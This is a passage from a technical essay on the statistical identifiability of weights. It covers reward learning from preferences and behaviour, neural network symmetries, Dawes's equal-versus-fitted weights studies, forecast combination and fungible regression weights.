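*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what various kinds of data leave undetermined, and finds that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options. A perfect judge always picks a response worth 5.0 over one worth 4.6, and would do the same if the first were worth 50. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of a judge's errors also reveals how far apart the two values are, so a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. But Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real mistakes don't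 follow the model's logistic curve, the inferred distances will be wrong however many comparisons there are.

### Attention and defaults

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, allows the noise to differ from one comparison to the next, because some differences are easier to notice than others. In this model,

log-odds of choosing A over B = d + a(r(A) − r(B)).

The nonnegative multiplier a reflects how much attention the judge gives to the differences between the two responses in this pair. The default d covers habits such as picking the response shown first or the one in a familiar format.

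Choices cannot separate the rewards, the multipliers a and the defaults d. For any rewards and multipliers, the model fits perfectly if each d equals the log-odds that remain unexplained. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, since any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair still fit if each a equals the log-odds divided by the reward gap.

Choice data cannot settle how much more judges value one attribute than another, even as a ratio. Suppose the log-odds of a choice rise by 0.6 with an extra point of helpfulness and by 0.2 with an extra point of harmlessness. Judges who value helpfulness three times as much would make these choices, which is the standard reading, but so would judges who value the two equally and give harmlessness a third as much attention. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a subtle harm is often harder to spot than an unhelpful answer.

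Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and most judges prefer the better response in every pair. At one setting, judges prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B first, because it gives each response a single score, and those scores have to account for B's large margin over C.

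An analyst can detect this kind of distortion because, if every response has a single score, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Xing checked such loops in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the log-odds' squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and pooling votes from many people and prompts could have caused it without any lapse of attention.

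Passing the test would not show that the ratio is right. If judges give harmlessness a third of the attention in every comparison, their choices still follow a single score, 0.6 times helpfulness plus 0.2 times harmlessness, so every loop sums to zero.

Breaking this tie requires a measurement other than the choice itself. Xing suggests response times, and tests them on 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference each time. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, and averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. In this task, however, large differences were also easy to see. Reward models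 have trouble when a large difference is hard to see, and this experiment provides little evidence on whether response times would reveal such a difference.

### Two anchors for a reward with its own variance

People may disagree much more about some responses than about others. To represent this, some reward models predict both an average reward r and a standard deviation s for each response. If the utility of each response is normally distributed, the probability of preferring A to B is

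F((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where F is the cumulative normal curve. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that adding a constant to all the averages leaves this probability unchanged, and so does multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same positive number. Ratios of weights survive both changes, but the size of the disagreement has no fixed meaning.

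The remedy is to ask two additional questions about single responses: is this response better than a low threshold t₁, and is it better than a high threshold t₂? Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two proportions of "yes" answers. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of answers place a response above the first and 31% above the second. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −0.5, so both s and r are about 1.33. One threshold would not be enough to determine s and r, because stretching all the rewards and standard deviations around it would not change any of the percentages.

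The anchors settle the scale only in units that the labeller supplies. Existing datasets rarely include such questions, so Fang and colleagues generated the labels from another reward model's scores or from a weighted sum of ratings on several quality dimensions. In the second case, the anchors depend on weights that somebody has already chosen.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what an agent does rather than from what judges prefer. Each action determines both the agent's immediate reward and its next state. An observer who sees an action cannot tell whether it is rewarding in itself or leads to something rewarding later.

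Potential shaping makes this ambiguity exact. Assign an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and let δ be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step further away. The shaped reward for action a is

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − δ × (expected Φ of the next state).

The formula subtracts an amount when the agent moves to a state and adds it back when the agent leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does.

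A hypothetical assistant can answer a question at once or write a plan first. After planning, it can finish carefully or quickly. It favors actions with higher value, choosing each with probability proportional to e^value, where the value of planning includes the value of what follows. The table gives three reward functions that differ only by shaping, with no discounting.

| Reward | Answer at once | Plan | Finish carefully | Finish quickly | Chance of planning, δ = 1 | Chance of planning, δ = 0.5 |
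|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning as a means | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 76% | 39% |
| Planning as an end | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 76% | 64% |
| Quick options set to zero | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 76% | 52% |

Without discounting, the assistant plans 76% of the time under all three rewards, and after planning it finishes carefully 88% of the time. But the first reward gives planning itself no value, the second gives it twice the value of careful finishing, and the third gives it a negative value. Ratios between the rewards for different steps are therefore meaningless here.

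Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward. They also showed that any other change, apart from positive linear rescaling, may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. A year later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Many rewards can fit the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action, because that behaviour doesn't show by how much the best action beats the others. Even a reward that is the same everywhere fits, because it makes every action optimal.

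Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that, like the assistant, take better actions more often but not always. They prove that each choice of potentials gives exactly one reward that explains the behaviour, and that no other rewards explain it. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour gives only 30 independent numbers, which leaves ten free, one per state. Economists already knew an equivalent result, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces. The prompt-dependent constant for chatbots is the special case with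 a single step, where the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

The last column of the table shows one way to break the tie, which is to add a second assistant that has the same reward but discounts the next step by half. The three rewards then predict different rates of planning. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount rates, or two sufficiently different environments, are usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant. They add that the result is stable only if the two situations differ enough in their effects. If they are too similar, finite data can turn an exact tie into a near tie, which is hardly better in practice.

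Economists usually break the tie by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose payoff the analyst specifies in advance. Kang calls this a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit the behaviour the model can represent. That is fair if the aim is to predict behaviour in the same environment, but for someone who wants to know which steps the agent values, the anchor is a substantive assumption. In the table, setting the rewards of the quick options to zero gives planning a negative reward, and the assistant's behaviour cannot confirm or refute that.

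Machine-learning researchers have tried to separate reward from potential using the data. Kang finds that one such method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, recovers the reward only if four conditions all hold: the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the data cover a suitably connected set of states, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

Judges can help if they compare fragments of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete episodes do not rule out shaping, while comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible step. For the assistant, judges could compare a plan without an answer to nothing at all. Under the first reward they would be indifferent, and under the second they would prefer the plan 88% of the time.

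Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour when they depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as 0 for success and 4 for failure, so an agent that maximises its expected total behaves the same way under both. If the success rate rises to 90%, the averages become 3.6 and 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on outcomes, behaviour in one environment can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently.

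### Interchangeable parameters in a neural network

The parameters of a neural network have ties of their own, which remain even if we know its output for every possible input. Take a network with two hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the attributes x, replaces negative results with zero, and passes the result on with another weight:

score = v₁ max(0, u₁·x) + v₂ max(0, u₂·x).

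Swapping the two units along with all their weights only changes the order of the sum. Multiplying the incoming weights u₂ by a positive number c and dividing the outgoing weight v₂ by c makes no difference either, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Doing this to every unit scales one layer up and the next one down. In the table below, the first incoming weight applies to helpfulness and the second to harmlessness. Response A has ratings of 7 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and response B has 5 and 8.

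| Version | Unit 1 in | Unit 1 out | Unit 2 in | Unit 2 out | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0 | 1 | 0, 0.2 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Units swapped | 0, 0.2 | 1 | 0.6, 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Unit 2 rescaled | 0.6, 0 | 1 | 0, 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Someone who looks only at the incoming weights of the rescaled network will conclude that harmlessness counts more than three times as much as helpfulness. Hidden units can be swapped whatever function they apply, and ten of them can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Rescaling requires a function that grows in proportion to its input, as this one does for positive values. These networks compute exactly the same function, while separately trained networks can differ in their outputs as well as in their weights.

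The same problem affects weights on a network's internal features. Reward models often end in a linear layer that combines such features into a score. If the features are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the weights might be 0.6 and 0.2. If the features are instead the sum and difference of those ratings, weights of 0.4 and 0.2 produce the same scores. A coefficient on an internal feature therefore has meaning only in relation to the other features.

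### Readings that survive the ties

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless when any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer to the question being asked. For preferences between responses to the same prompt, the answer must therefore not depend on the level of the scores or on their unit. The ratio of two weights meets this requirement if the reward is linear, the attributes vary independently, and judges attend equally to both attributes, but it fails if judges may attend to one more than the other.

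For behaviour over several steps, a reading must not change under reward shaping. This rules out most claims about which step an agent values for its own sake, but not predictions of what it will do in the same environment. For neural networks, a reading must not depend on the order or internal scale of the units. Exchange rates measured from the outputs meet this requirement. In every version of the small network, three extra points of harmlessness make up for the loss of one point of helpfulness.

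When a question fails the condition, the possible answers may still be close together. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes considering all the rewards that fit the data and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across them. For the action that succeeds half the time, suppose we know only that its average reward is 2 and that neither outcome has a negative reward. If the success rate rose to 90%, its average reward could be anything from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 2, which could be off by as much as 1.6. At the original success rate, not knowing the two individual rewards causes no error, because we already know their average.

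## Comparisons of equal weights with fitted weights on new data

With unlimited data, fitted weights predict new cases at least as well as equal weights do, and better unless the best weights are equal. But equal weights often predict better with the sample sizes researchers have. The best-known evidence comes from five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974 and Dawes reported again in 1979.

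In the first comparison, 29 clinical psychologists read the personality profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with eleven scores each, and predicted whether a later diagnosis would be psychosis or neurosis. In the second, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 other students there, all in their first year of psychology, from ten attributes that included test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. In the third, 41 Oregon students predicted the grades of the same 90 students from the same attributes. In the fourth, the admissions committee judged 111 graduate students at Oregon, whom the faculty later rated. The attributes were admission test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college, and usable committee ratings existed for only 23 of the students. In the fifth, experimenters assigned values to ellipses using a formula based on their size,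 eccentricity and greyness, and participants estimated those values, with feedback after every trial.

The table gives correlations with the outcome. For the models of judges, the researchers estimated each judge's weights by regression and used them in place of the judge. The weights in the last column were fitted and tested on the same cases, so when the sample is small, that column overstates how well regression predicts.

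| Outcome | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
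| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights predicted better than the average judge in every task. They also beat regression on new cases in three of four rows, but two of those three rows cover the same students, so the result is two wins and one loss. The ellipses can't count as another win because each ellipse's value was ij + jk + ik, with one letter for each dimension, which made the three dimensions equally important by construction.

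For the psychiatric patients, equal weights predicted much less well than regression. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the outcome, compared with 0.46 for regression, so they explained 12% of the variance instead of 21%.

### Random weights and the judges' expertise

In every row, the models of the judges predicted better than the judges. In 1971 Dawes had explained such results by saying that judges follow valid principles inconsistently. On his account, fatigue, boredom or a run of strong applicants sways them, and a regression fitted to their judgments removes these influences and keeps the principles. If he was right, the weights would represent the judges' expertise.

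Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* after a test with random weights changed his mind. An assistant scaled every attribute so that higher values went with better outcomes, then drew a number from a normal distribution for each attribute and used its absolute value as the weight, repeating this 10,000 times for each data set. On average, the random weights did better than the judges' weights in three rows, about as well for the psychiatric patients, and worse for the ellipses. Drawing the weights from a rectangular distribution made essentially no difference.

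The judges' weights had the correct signs and never varied, both of which gave them an advantage over the judges. Random weights with the correct signs share both advantages, so the success of the judges' weights does not show that they captured anything beyond the signs. If a regression on a committee's decisions puts four times as much weight on test scores as on grades, and the resulting composite predicts well, the four-to-one ratio may have contributed nothing. Dawes also concluded that linear models are "lousy models of human judgment" because the data fit them too easily, though he was not quite ready to give up the idea that they distil expertise.

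The ellipse experiment suggests that judges can learn more than the direction of each effect. If the three dimensions are uncorrelated, a randomly weighted composite has an average correlation of 0.87 with the equally weighted one. Multiplying this by 0.97 gives 0.84, which matches the figure in the table. The models of the judges reached 0.89, so their weights must have been closer to the correct equal weights than random ones usually are. These participants were told the right answer after every trial, but admissions committees and clinicians rarely get such feedback.

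### Why fitted weights lose on small samples

A fitted weight vector consists of the best weights plus errors from sampling. Correlated attributes make the errors larger, but mostly in directions where errors cost little accuracy, and for least squares the two effects cancel. With k attributes and n cases, the average loss of explained variance is roughly

k(1 − R²)/n,

where R² is the variance that the best weights explain. An analyst who uses equal weights has to estimate only the overall scale, which costs (1 − R²)/n. But equal weights also carry a fixed loss D, the difference between the variance that the best weights explain and the variance that equal weights explain. The two methods break even at

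n* ≈ (k − 1)(1 − R²)/D.

Fitted weights predict better on average when the sample is larger than this critical size, and equal weights do when it is smaller. Dawes credits Einhorn and Hogarth, and also Srinivasan, with treating the problem analytically. Srinivasan derived such a critical size.

Suppose four attributes all correlate with each other at 0.5 and have best weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The best weights explain 42% of the variance, and equal weights explain 40%. The critical sample size is 3 × 0.58/0.02, or 87. With 60 cases, equal weights should predict better than fitted weights, even though the best weights for two of the attributes are three times those for the other two.

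The formula accounts for most of Dawes and Corrigan's results. For the psychiatric patients, it gives a critical size of about 80, and the sample had 861 patients. For the Illinois grades, after a correction for overfitting, it gives somewhat over 100, and the sample had 90 students. The faculty ratings fit the formula less well. Their critical size is about 35, and Dawes fitted the weights on half of the 111 students, so the two methods should have predicted about equally well, but regression reached a correlation of 0.38 and equal weights 0.48. This gap may be due to chance, because a correlation measured on 55 students has a standard error of about 0.12.

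Dawes also gives the rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per attribute before they predict new data better than equal weights. This matches the formula when the best weights leave 80% of the variance unexplained and equal weights leave about a further 5% of the variance unexplained. No single ratio is right in general, because D varies so much. If the best weights are equal, D is zero and fitted weights never predict as well as equal weights.

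This is probably why simulations disagree about how many cases fitted weights need to match or beat equal weights. *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020) summarises several of them. Schmidt (1971) found no advantage for fitted weights below 200 cases, while Dorans and Drasgow (1978) found that they catch up at about 120. Claudy (1972) found that with only 20 cases, equal weights did best in 16 of 18 artificial populations. Equal weights did best at every sample size Claudy tried in populations where the attributes predicted the outcome about equally well and had correlations between 0 and 0.4 with each other.

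### A juvenile court with thousands of cases

Larger samples reduce the noise but do not always show which weights predict better. Gottfredson and Snyder (2005), in *The Mathematics of Risk Classification*, used the records of 9,476 young people aged 8 to 15 who were referred to the juvenile court of Maricopa County, Arizona, in 1990 to predict who would return with a new complaint within two years. They constructed each score on 1,924 cases and tested it on the other 7,552.

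| Method | Correlation, construction cases | Correlation, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nine items, one point each | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| Fifteen items, one point each | 0.404 | 0.392 |
| Linear regression, five attributes | 0.419 | 0.397 |
| Logistic regression, five attributes | 0.387 | 0.368 |
| Separate regressions for those with and without earlier referrals | 0.475 | 0.421 |

The fifteen-item scale and the linear regression differ by 0.005 on new cases, which is too little to distinguish them even with 7,552 cases. When Gottfredson and Snyder used each method to sort the young people into five risk groups, the two groupings correlated at 0.92. The clearest gain came from using separate weight vectors for newcomers and those already known to the court. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the methods also used different attributes.

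The two scores give quite different impressions of what matters. Each item on the scale counts for one point, but eleven of the fifteen items record some aspect of the young person's past with the court, so that past dominates the score. The scale ignores age, which the regression includes. The regression's standardised weights are 0.22 for having any earlier referral, 0.15 for being male, 0.14 for the number of earlier referrals, and 0.06 for age.

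Age even has opposite signs in the two regressions. In the linear one, each additional year raises the predicted probability of a return by 1.8 percentage points. In the logistic one, each year multiplies the odds by 0.93, so older children appear less likely to return. This seems to be because the printed logistic equation has no constant. Without one, it gives an average-aged white girl with no earlier referral an 18% chance of returning, which matches the observed rate for such girls. Since everybody in the sample was at least eight, the negative weight on age could lower all the predictions, as a negative constant would. Anyone who inferred the court's priorities or the causes of reoffending from this coefficient would get the direction wrong, and could not detect the error from a correlation of 0.368 on new cases.

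### Elections and economic forecasts

Election forecasters have very few cases. A model fitted to the US presidential elections from 1948 to 2012 has 17, enough for only one attribute under the rule of 15 to 20 cases per attribute. Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2016) replaced the fitted weights in published econometric election models with equal ones, which reduced the forecast error by 10%. Damping the estimated weights did not help. When they put all the different variables from the models into equally weighted indices, the error fell by 26% on average. Much of that gain may come from the additional variables, since combining the models' forecasts reduced the error by 25%. In *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, Graefe (2015) concludes that fitted weights are useful with large, reliable data sets and few attributes, and have little or no value with small, noisy ones.

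*The PollyVote forecast for the 2024 US presidential election* applies equal weights twice, first averaging the forecasts within each of four methods (polls, expectations, models and naive forecasts) and then averaging the four results. With ten models and two naive forecasts, for example, each model would get a weight of 1/40 and each naive forecast 1/8. As with the court's fifteen items, what "equal" means depends on how the inputs are grouped. PollyVote's case for averaging is that a method's past accuracy is often a poor guide to its future accuracy.

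Economists call the same pattern the forecast combination puzzle. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to weight forecasts to minimize the combination's expected squared error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recounts that these weights perform poorly in practice, and that Stock and Watson (2004) repeatedly found that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones and gave the puzzle its name.

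A case with two unbiased forecasts makes the result less puzzling. Suppose the errors of the first have a standard deviation of 1, those of the second 1.1, and the errors correlate at 0.8. The best weight on the first forecast is

(1.1² − 0.8 × 1.1)/(1² + 1.1² − 2 × 0.8 × 1.1) = 0.33/0.45 ≈ 0.73.

The best weights put nearly three times as much weight on the first forecast as on the second because its errors are slightly smaller. Their average squared error is 0.968, only 2.5% lower than the 0.993 from equal weights. Estimating the weight from n past forecasts adds about 0.968/n to the error, so the forecaster needs about 40 past forecasts for fitted weights to match equal weights. With quarterly data that takes ten years, and the relative accuracy of the two forecasts may have changed by then.

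Recent work still treats equal weights as a serious alternative to fitted ones. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) compares equal and optimal weights for forecasts of the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, and identifies estimation uncertainty as the weakness of the optimal weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* uses the pattern of past errors to correct the combined forecast instead of optimizing the weights. It favors correcting the average once over correcting each forecast separately, because each additional correction also has to be estimated.

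Because real data are scarce, *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series that mix two standard forecasting models in known random proportions. The network learns to estimate the best weights and forecasts directly from a series. This works even though the two kinds of model overlap, which makes the proportions hard to identify. However, the forecaster must assume that real series arise in the same way as the simulated ones.

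### When fitted weights clearly win

Ayres doubts that equal weights should be the default. The simulation used four attributes and ten artificial populations of a million cases each. It drew 1,000 samples of 150 cases and 1,000 of 200 from each population, fitted the weights on each sample and tested them on the whole population. Fitted weights did better in 16 of the 20 combinations of population and sample size. Equal weights did slightly better, but only where all four attributes correlated equally with the outcome. In one such case, with samples of 150 and correlations of 0.3 between the attributes, equal weights explained 18.9% of the variance and fitted weights explained 17.4%.

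Fitted weights had their largest advantage when two attributes correlated at 0.5 with the outcome and the other two at 0.1. They then explained 40.6% of the variance, compared with 18.9% for equal weights, again with samples of 150 and correlations of 0.3 between attributes. The best weights in this population are 0.44 for the strong attributes and −0.13 for the weak ones. Equal weights therefore have the wrong sign on half of the attributes, although all four correlate positively with the outcome. In the other populations where fitted weights predicted better, the best weights for the weak attributes were at most 0.06 and sometimes negative.

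The formula above puts the critical sample size below 60 in all of these populations, so samples of 150 and 200 were bound to favour fitted weights. Ayres chose these sizes because earlier studies had shown that equal weights do better in small samples. The simulation is good evidence that equal weights fail when some attributes should have zero or negative weight, but much weaker evidence about cases where every attribute should have a fair amount of weight.

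Ayres also finds that higher correlations between attributes help fitted weights. The simulation holds each attribute's correlation with the outcome constant, so higher correlations between attributes drive the best weights further apart and increase D. The finding seems to contradict the flat maximum because higher correlations reduce D when the best weights are held constant instead.

Opposing signs may also explain the psychiatric data. Dawes mentions that a diagnosis of psychosis becomes more likely with higher schizophrenia and paranoia scores and lower depression scores. If very disturbed patients tend to score highly on all three, the diagnosis depends on the contrast between the scales. Reversing the depression scale then makes it correlate negatively with the other two, and the division of weight matters a good deal when correlations are negative. With 78 patients per attribute,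 the sample was also large enough to estimate that division.

### What a tie shows about the true weights

When equal and fitted weights tie on new data, the available cases cannot show which weights predict more accurately. The true weights may still differ, even if equal weights win, as the example with best weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 shows. At its critical size of 87 cases, equal and fitted weights tie on average, and a standard test at the 5% level would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting that the true weights differ. Even if the best weights were known, it would take about 900 new cases to have an 80% chance of showing that they predict better than equal ones.

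A model that puts all its weight on one variable can also predict about as well as one that uses several. In Libby (1976), 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and linear models in other studies of the same task reached about 78% on new cases. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of Libby's firms correctly. This doesn't show that the other ratios have no bearing on bankruptcy, just as a tie with equal weights doesn't show that all of them matter equally.

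Ties between models are convenient for people who only want predictions. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) describes the flat maximum as a failure of statistical methods to differentiate between competing models, and argues that it is useful because designers of credit scores can choose whichever model is cheapest to build and easiest to use. But if designers chose the weights for convenience, the weights are evidence of what was convenient, not of priorities, even if they predict well.

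A tie also holds only for the kind of cases tested. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) warns that the literature on equal weights does not establish that linear models predict better in unseen environments, and that the best linear approximation in one environment may not be the best in another. If two composites predict equally well on a full set of options, one can still predict better than the other on the conflicting options that McClelland studied.

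Showing that two true weights are equal or nearly equal requires a precise estimate of the difference between them. In the example with 87 cases, the estimated difference between a weight of 0.3 and one of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.16. A typical 95% interval would run from −0.12 to 0.52, which includes zero, small differences in the wrong direction, and differences more than twice the true one. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 930 cases.

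## Calculations of how far the weights can move before predictions suffer

Comparing weight vectors on new cases can show a tie only among the vectors compared, but a calculation can cover all possible weight vectors. The analyst chooses the largest acceptable loss of explained variance, δ, and finds every weight vector that loses no more than δ. These vectors form the near-optimal set, or Rashomon set.

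### The ellipsoid of near-optimal weights

For a linear model, errors γ in the weights cost γ′Rγ, so the near-optimal set contains every weight vector w for which

(w − b)′R(w − b) ≤ δ.

With two attributes, this is the inside of an ellipse centred on the best weights b, and with three or more it is an ellipsoid. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove this in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares is the case with no penalty. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) shows that the ellipsoid becomes a ball when the attributes are uncorrelated. Correlations stretch the ball in the directions where the effects of weight changes on the predictions nearly cancel out.

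A ridge penalty shrinks the ellipsoid of near-optimal weights, mostly along its longest axes. This shrinkage comes from the analyst's preference for small weights, so a small ellipsoid under a heavy penalty is not evidence that the data determine the weights.

To find the range of a single weight, suppose the weight on attribute j moves by g. The other weights can compensate by cancelling the part of attribute j that the other attributes predict. If they predict a share Rⱼ² of its variance, the remaining change in the composite has a variance of g²(1 − Rⱼ²). Setting this equal to δ gives the range

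bⱼ ± √(δ/(1 − Rⱼ²)) = bⱼ ± √(δ·(R⁻¹)ⱼⱼ),

where (R⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of the correlation matrix. Statisticians call this entry the variance inflation factor. It is 1 for an attribute that is uncorrelated with the others and grows without limit as the others come to predict it perfectly.

Take three attributes that all correlate at 0.6 with each other and all have a best weight of 0.3. Together they explain 0.594 of the variance, and any two of them explain 0.45 of the variance of the third. If we accept a loss of 0.01 in explained variance, each weight can range over 0.30 ± √(0.01/0.55), or 0.30 ± 0.135. When the first attribute's weight is at its upper limit, the weights are 0.435, 0.249 and 0.249, so it counts 1.7 times as much as each of the others. At its lower limit, they are 0.165, 0.351 and 0.351, so it counts less than half as much.

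The same reasoning works for any weighted combination of the weights. For a combination with multipliers c, the range is c′b ± √(δ·c′R⁻¹c).

| Quantity | Best value | Range at a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.30 | 0.165 to 0.435 |
| Difference between two weights | 0 | −0.224 to 0.224 |
| Sum of the three weights | 0.90 | 0.783 to 1.017 |

A single weight can change by 45%, but the sum of the three weights can change by only 13%. A reader can therefore be fairly confident about the three attributes' combined weight, but much less confident about how it is divided among them.

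### Fungible weights

Some weight vectors in the ellipsoid are just too large or too small overall, which doesn't affect rankings. Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, studied alternatives that all have exactly the same, slightly reduced accuracy. One way to generate them is as follows:

1. Choose the loss δ. If the best weights explain R² of the variance, the alternative predictions must correlate with the best predictions at r = √(1 − δ/R²).
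2. Multiply the best weights by r². This gives the centre of the set.
3. Draw a random weight vector and adjust it so that its composite is uncorrelated with the best composite and has a variance of 1. Call the result u.
4. Add r√δ times u to the centre.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get more weight vectors.

Every weight vector made this way explains exactly R² − δ, and rescaling it would not improve it.

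A continuum requires at least three attributes because the vector u in step 3 has one entry per attribute and must meet two conditions. With two attributes, the only solutions are u and −u. With three, there are infinitely many solutions, which form a closed curve.

In the example with three equal weights, all of the following explain 58.4% of the variance instead of 59.4%:

| First weight | Second weight | Third weight | First weight divided by third |
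|---|---|---|---|
| 0.423 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 1.83 |
| 0.167 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.47 |
| 0.406 | 0.295 | 0.184 | 2.20 |
| 0.184 | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.45 |

The last two put the attributes in opposite orders of importance, yet their composites correlate at 0.966.

Real data behave in much the same way. A worked example by OARC, a computing support group at UCLA, predicts the writing scores of 200 students from their reading, mathematics and science scores. The best weights explain 46.7% of the variance. The table shows the range of each weight if the analyst accepts explaining half a percentage point less.

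| Attribute | Best weight | Lowest fungible weight | Highest fungible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.255 | 0.155 | 0.350 |
| Mathematics | 0.316 | 0.217 | 0.408 |
| Science | 0.211 | 0.114 | 0.303 |

All the weights stay positive, but any of the three subjects can have the largest weight and any can have the smallest. Equal weights lose only 0.2 percentage points here. *Interrogating the validity of cumulative indices of environmental and genetic risk* notes that the problem of fungible weights largely disappears if equal weighting is justified, because there are then fewer weights to estimate. The small loss alone does not justify equal weighting, just as a tie on new cases would not.

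In *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, Waller and Jones (2009) search for the set of fungible weights that, as a whole, differs most from the best weights. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 when the weights are proportional and 0 when the vectors are at right angles. With three attributes, finding the most dissimilar set means computing the cosine at each point on the closed curve and taking the lowest. They illustrate the method with a regression of executive pay.

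Two weight vectors can have a cosine close to 1 and still rank the predictors differently in importance. The students' weights with reading at 0.350 have a cosine of 0.97 with the best weights, even though reading has moved from second place to first.

### What makes a weight's range wide

Suppose the analyst fixes r, the correlation between the alternative and the best predictions. Waller's conditions then imply that the fungible range of weight j has a width of

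2r√(1 − r²) × √(variance explained without attribute j × (R⁻¹)ⱼⱼ).

The weight on attribute j can therefore move a long way if the other attributes can substitute for attribute j, either because they predict the outcome well or because they predict attribute j. If no other attribute correlates with the outcome, the range has zero width.

Researchers later computed these ranges for 1,331 combinations of correlations with two attributes and 109,129 with three. With r at 0.90, the widest range was 0.45 for two attributes and 1.24 for three. In the three-attribute case, the other attributes' correlations with the outcome, together with their interaction, accounted for 84% of the variation in width. Adding the variance inflation factor, which measures overlap between attributes, raised this to 90%. The researchers concluded that overlap has a surprisingly small effect.

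Their design partly explains this conclusion. None of its correlations exceeded 0.5, which limits how much the attributes can overlap. Fixing r at 0.90 also allows a loss of 19% of the variance the best weights explain, so the allowed loss is larger when the attributes predict well. If the analyst fixes the absolute loss δ instead, the range of weights in the ellipsoid depends only on δ and the overlap.

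The number of attributes seems to matter in these calculations, but Jones (2013), in *Fungible weights in logistic regression*, simulated 64 populations and found that it had no appreciable effect. The formula for the width suggests how both can be true, since it doesn't contain the number of attributes. An extra attribute widens the range only if it helps the others predict the outcome or attribute j.

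### Why more data do not narrow the range

A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample locates the best weight. For least squares, the 95% interval is roughly

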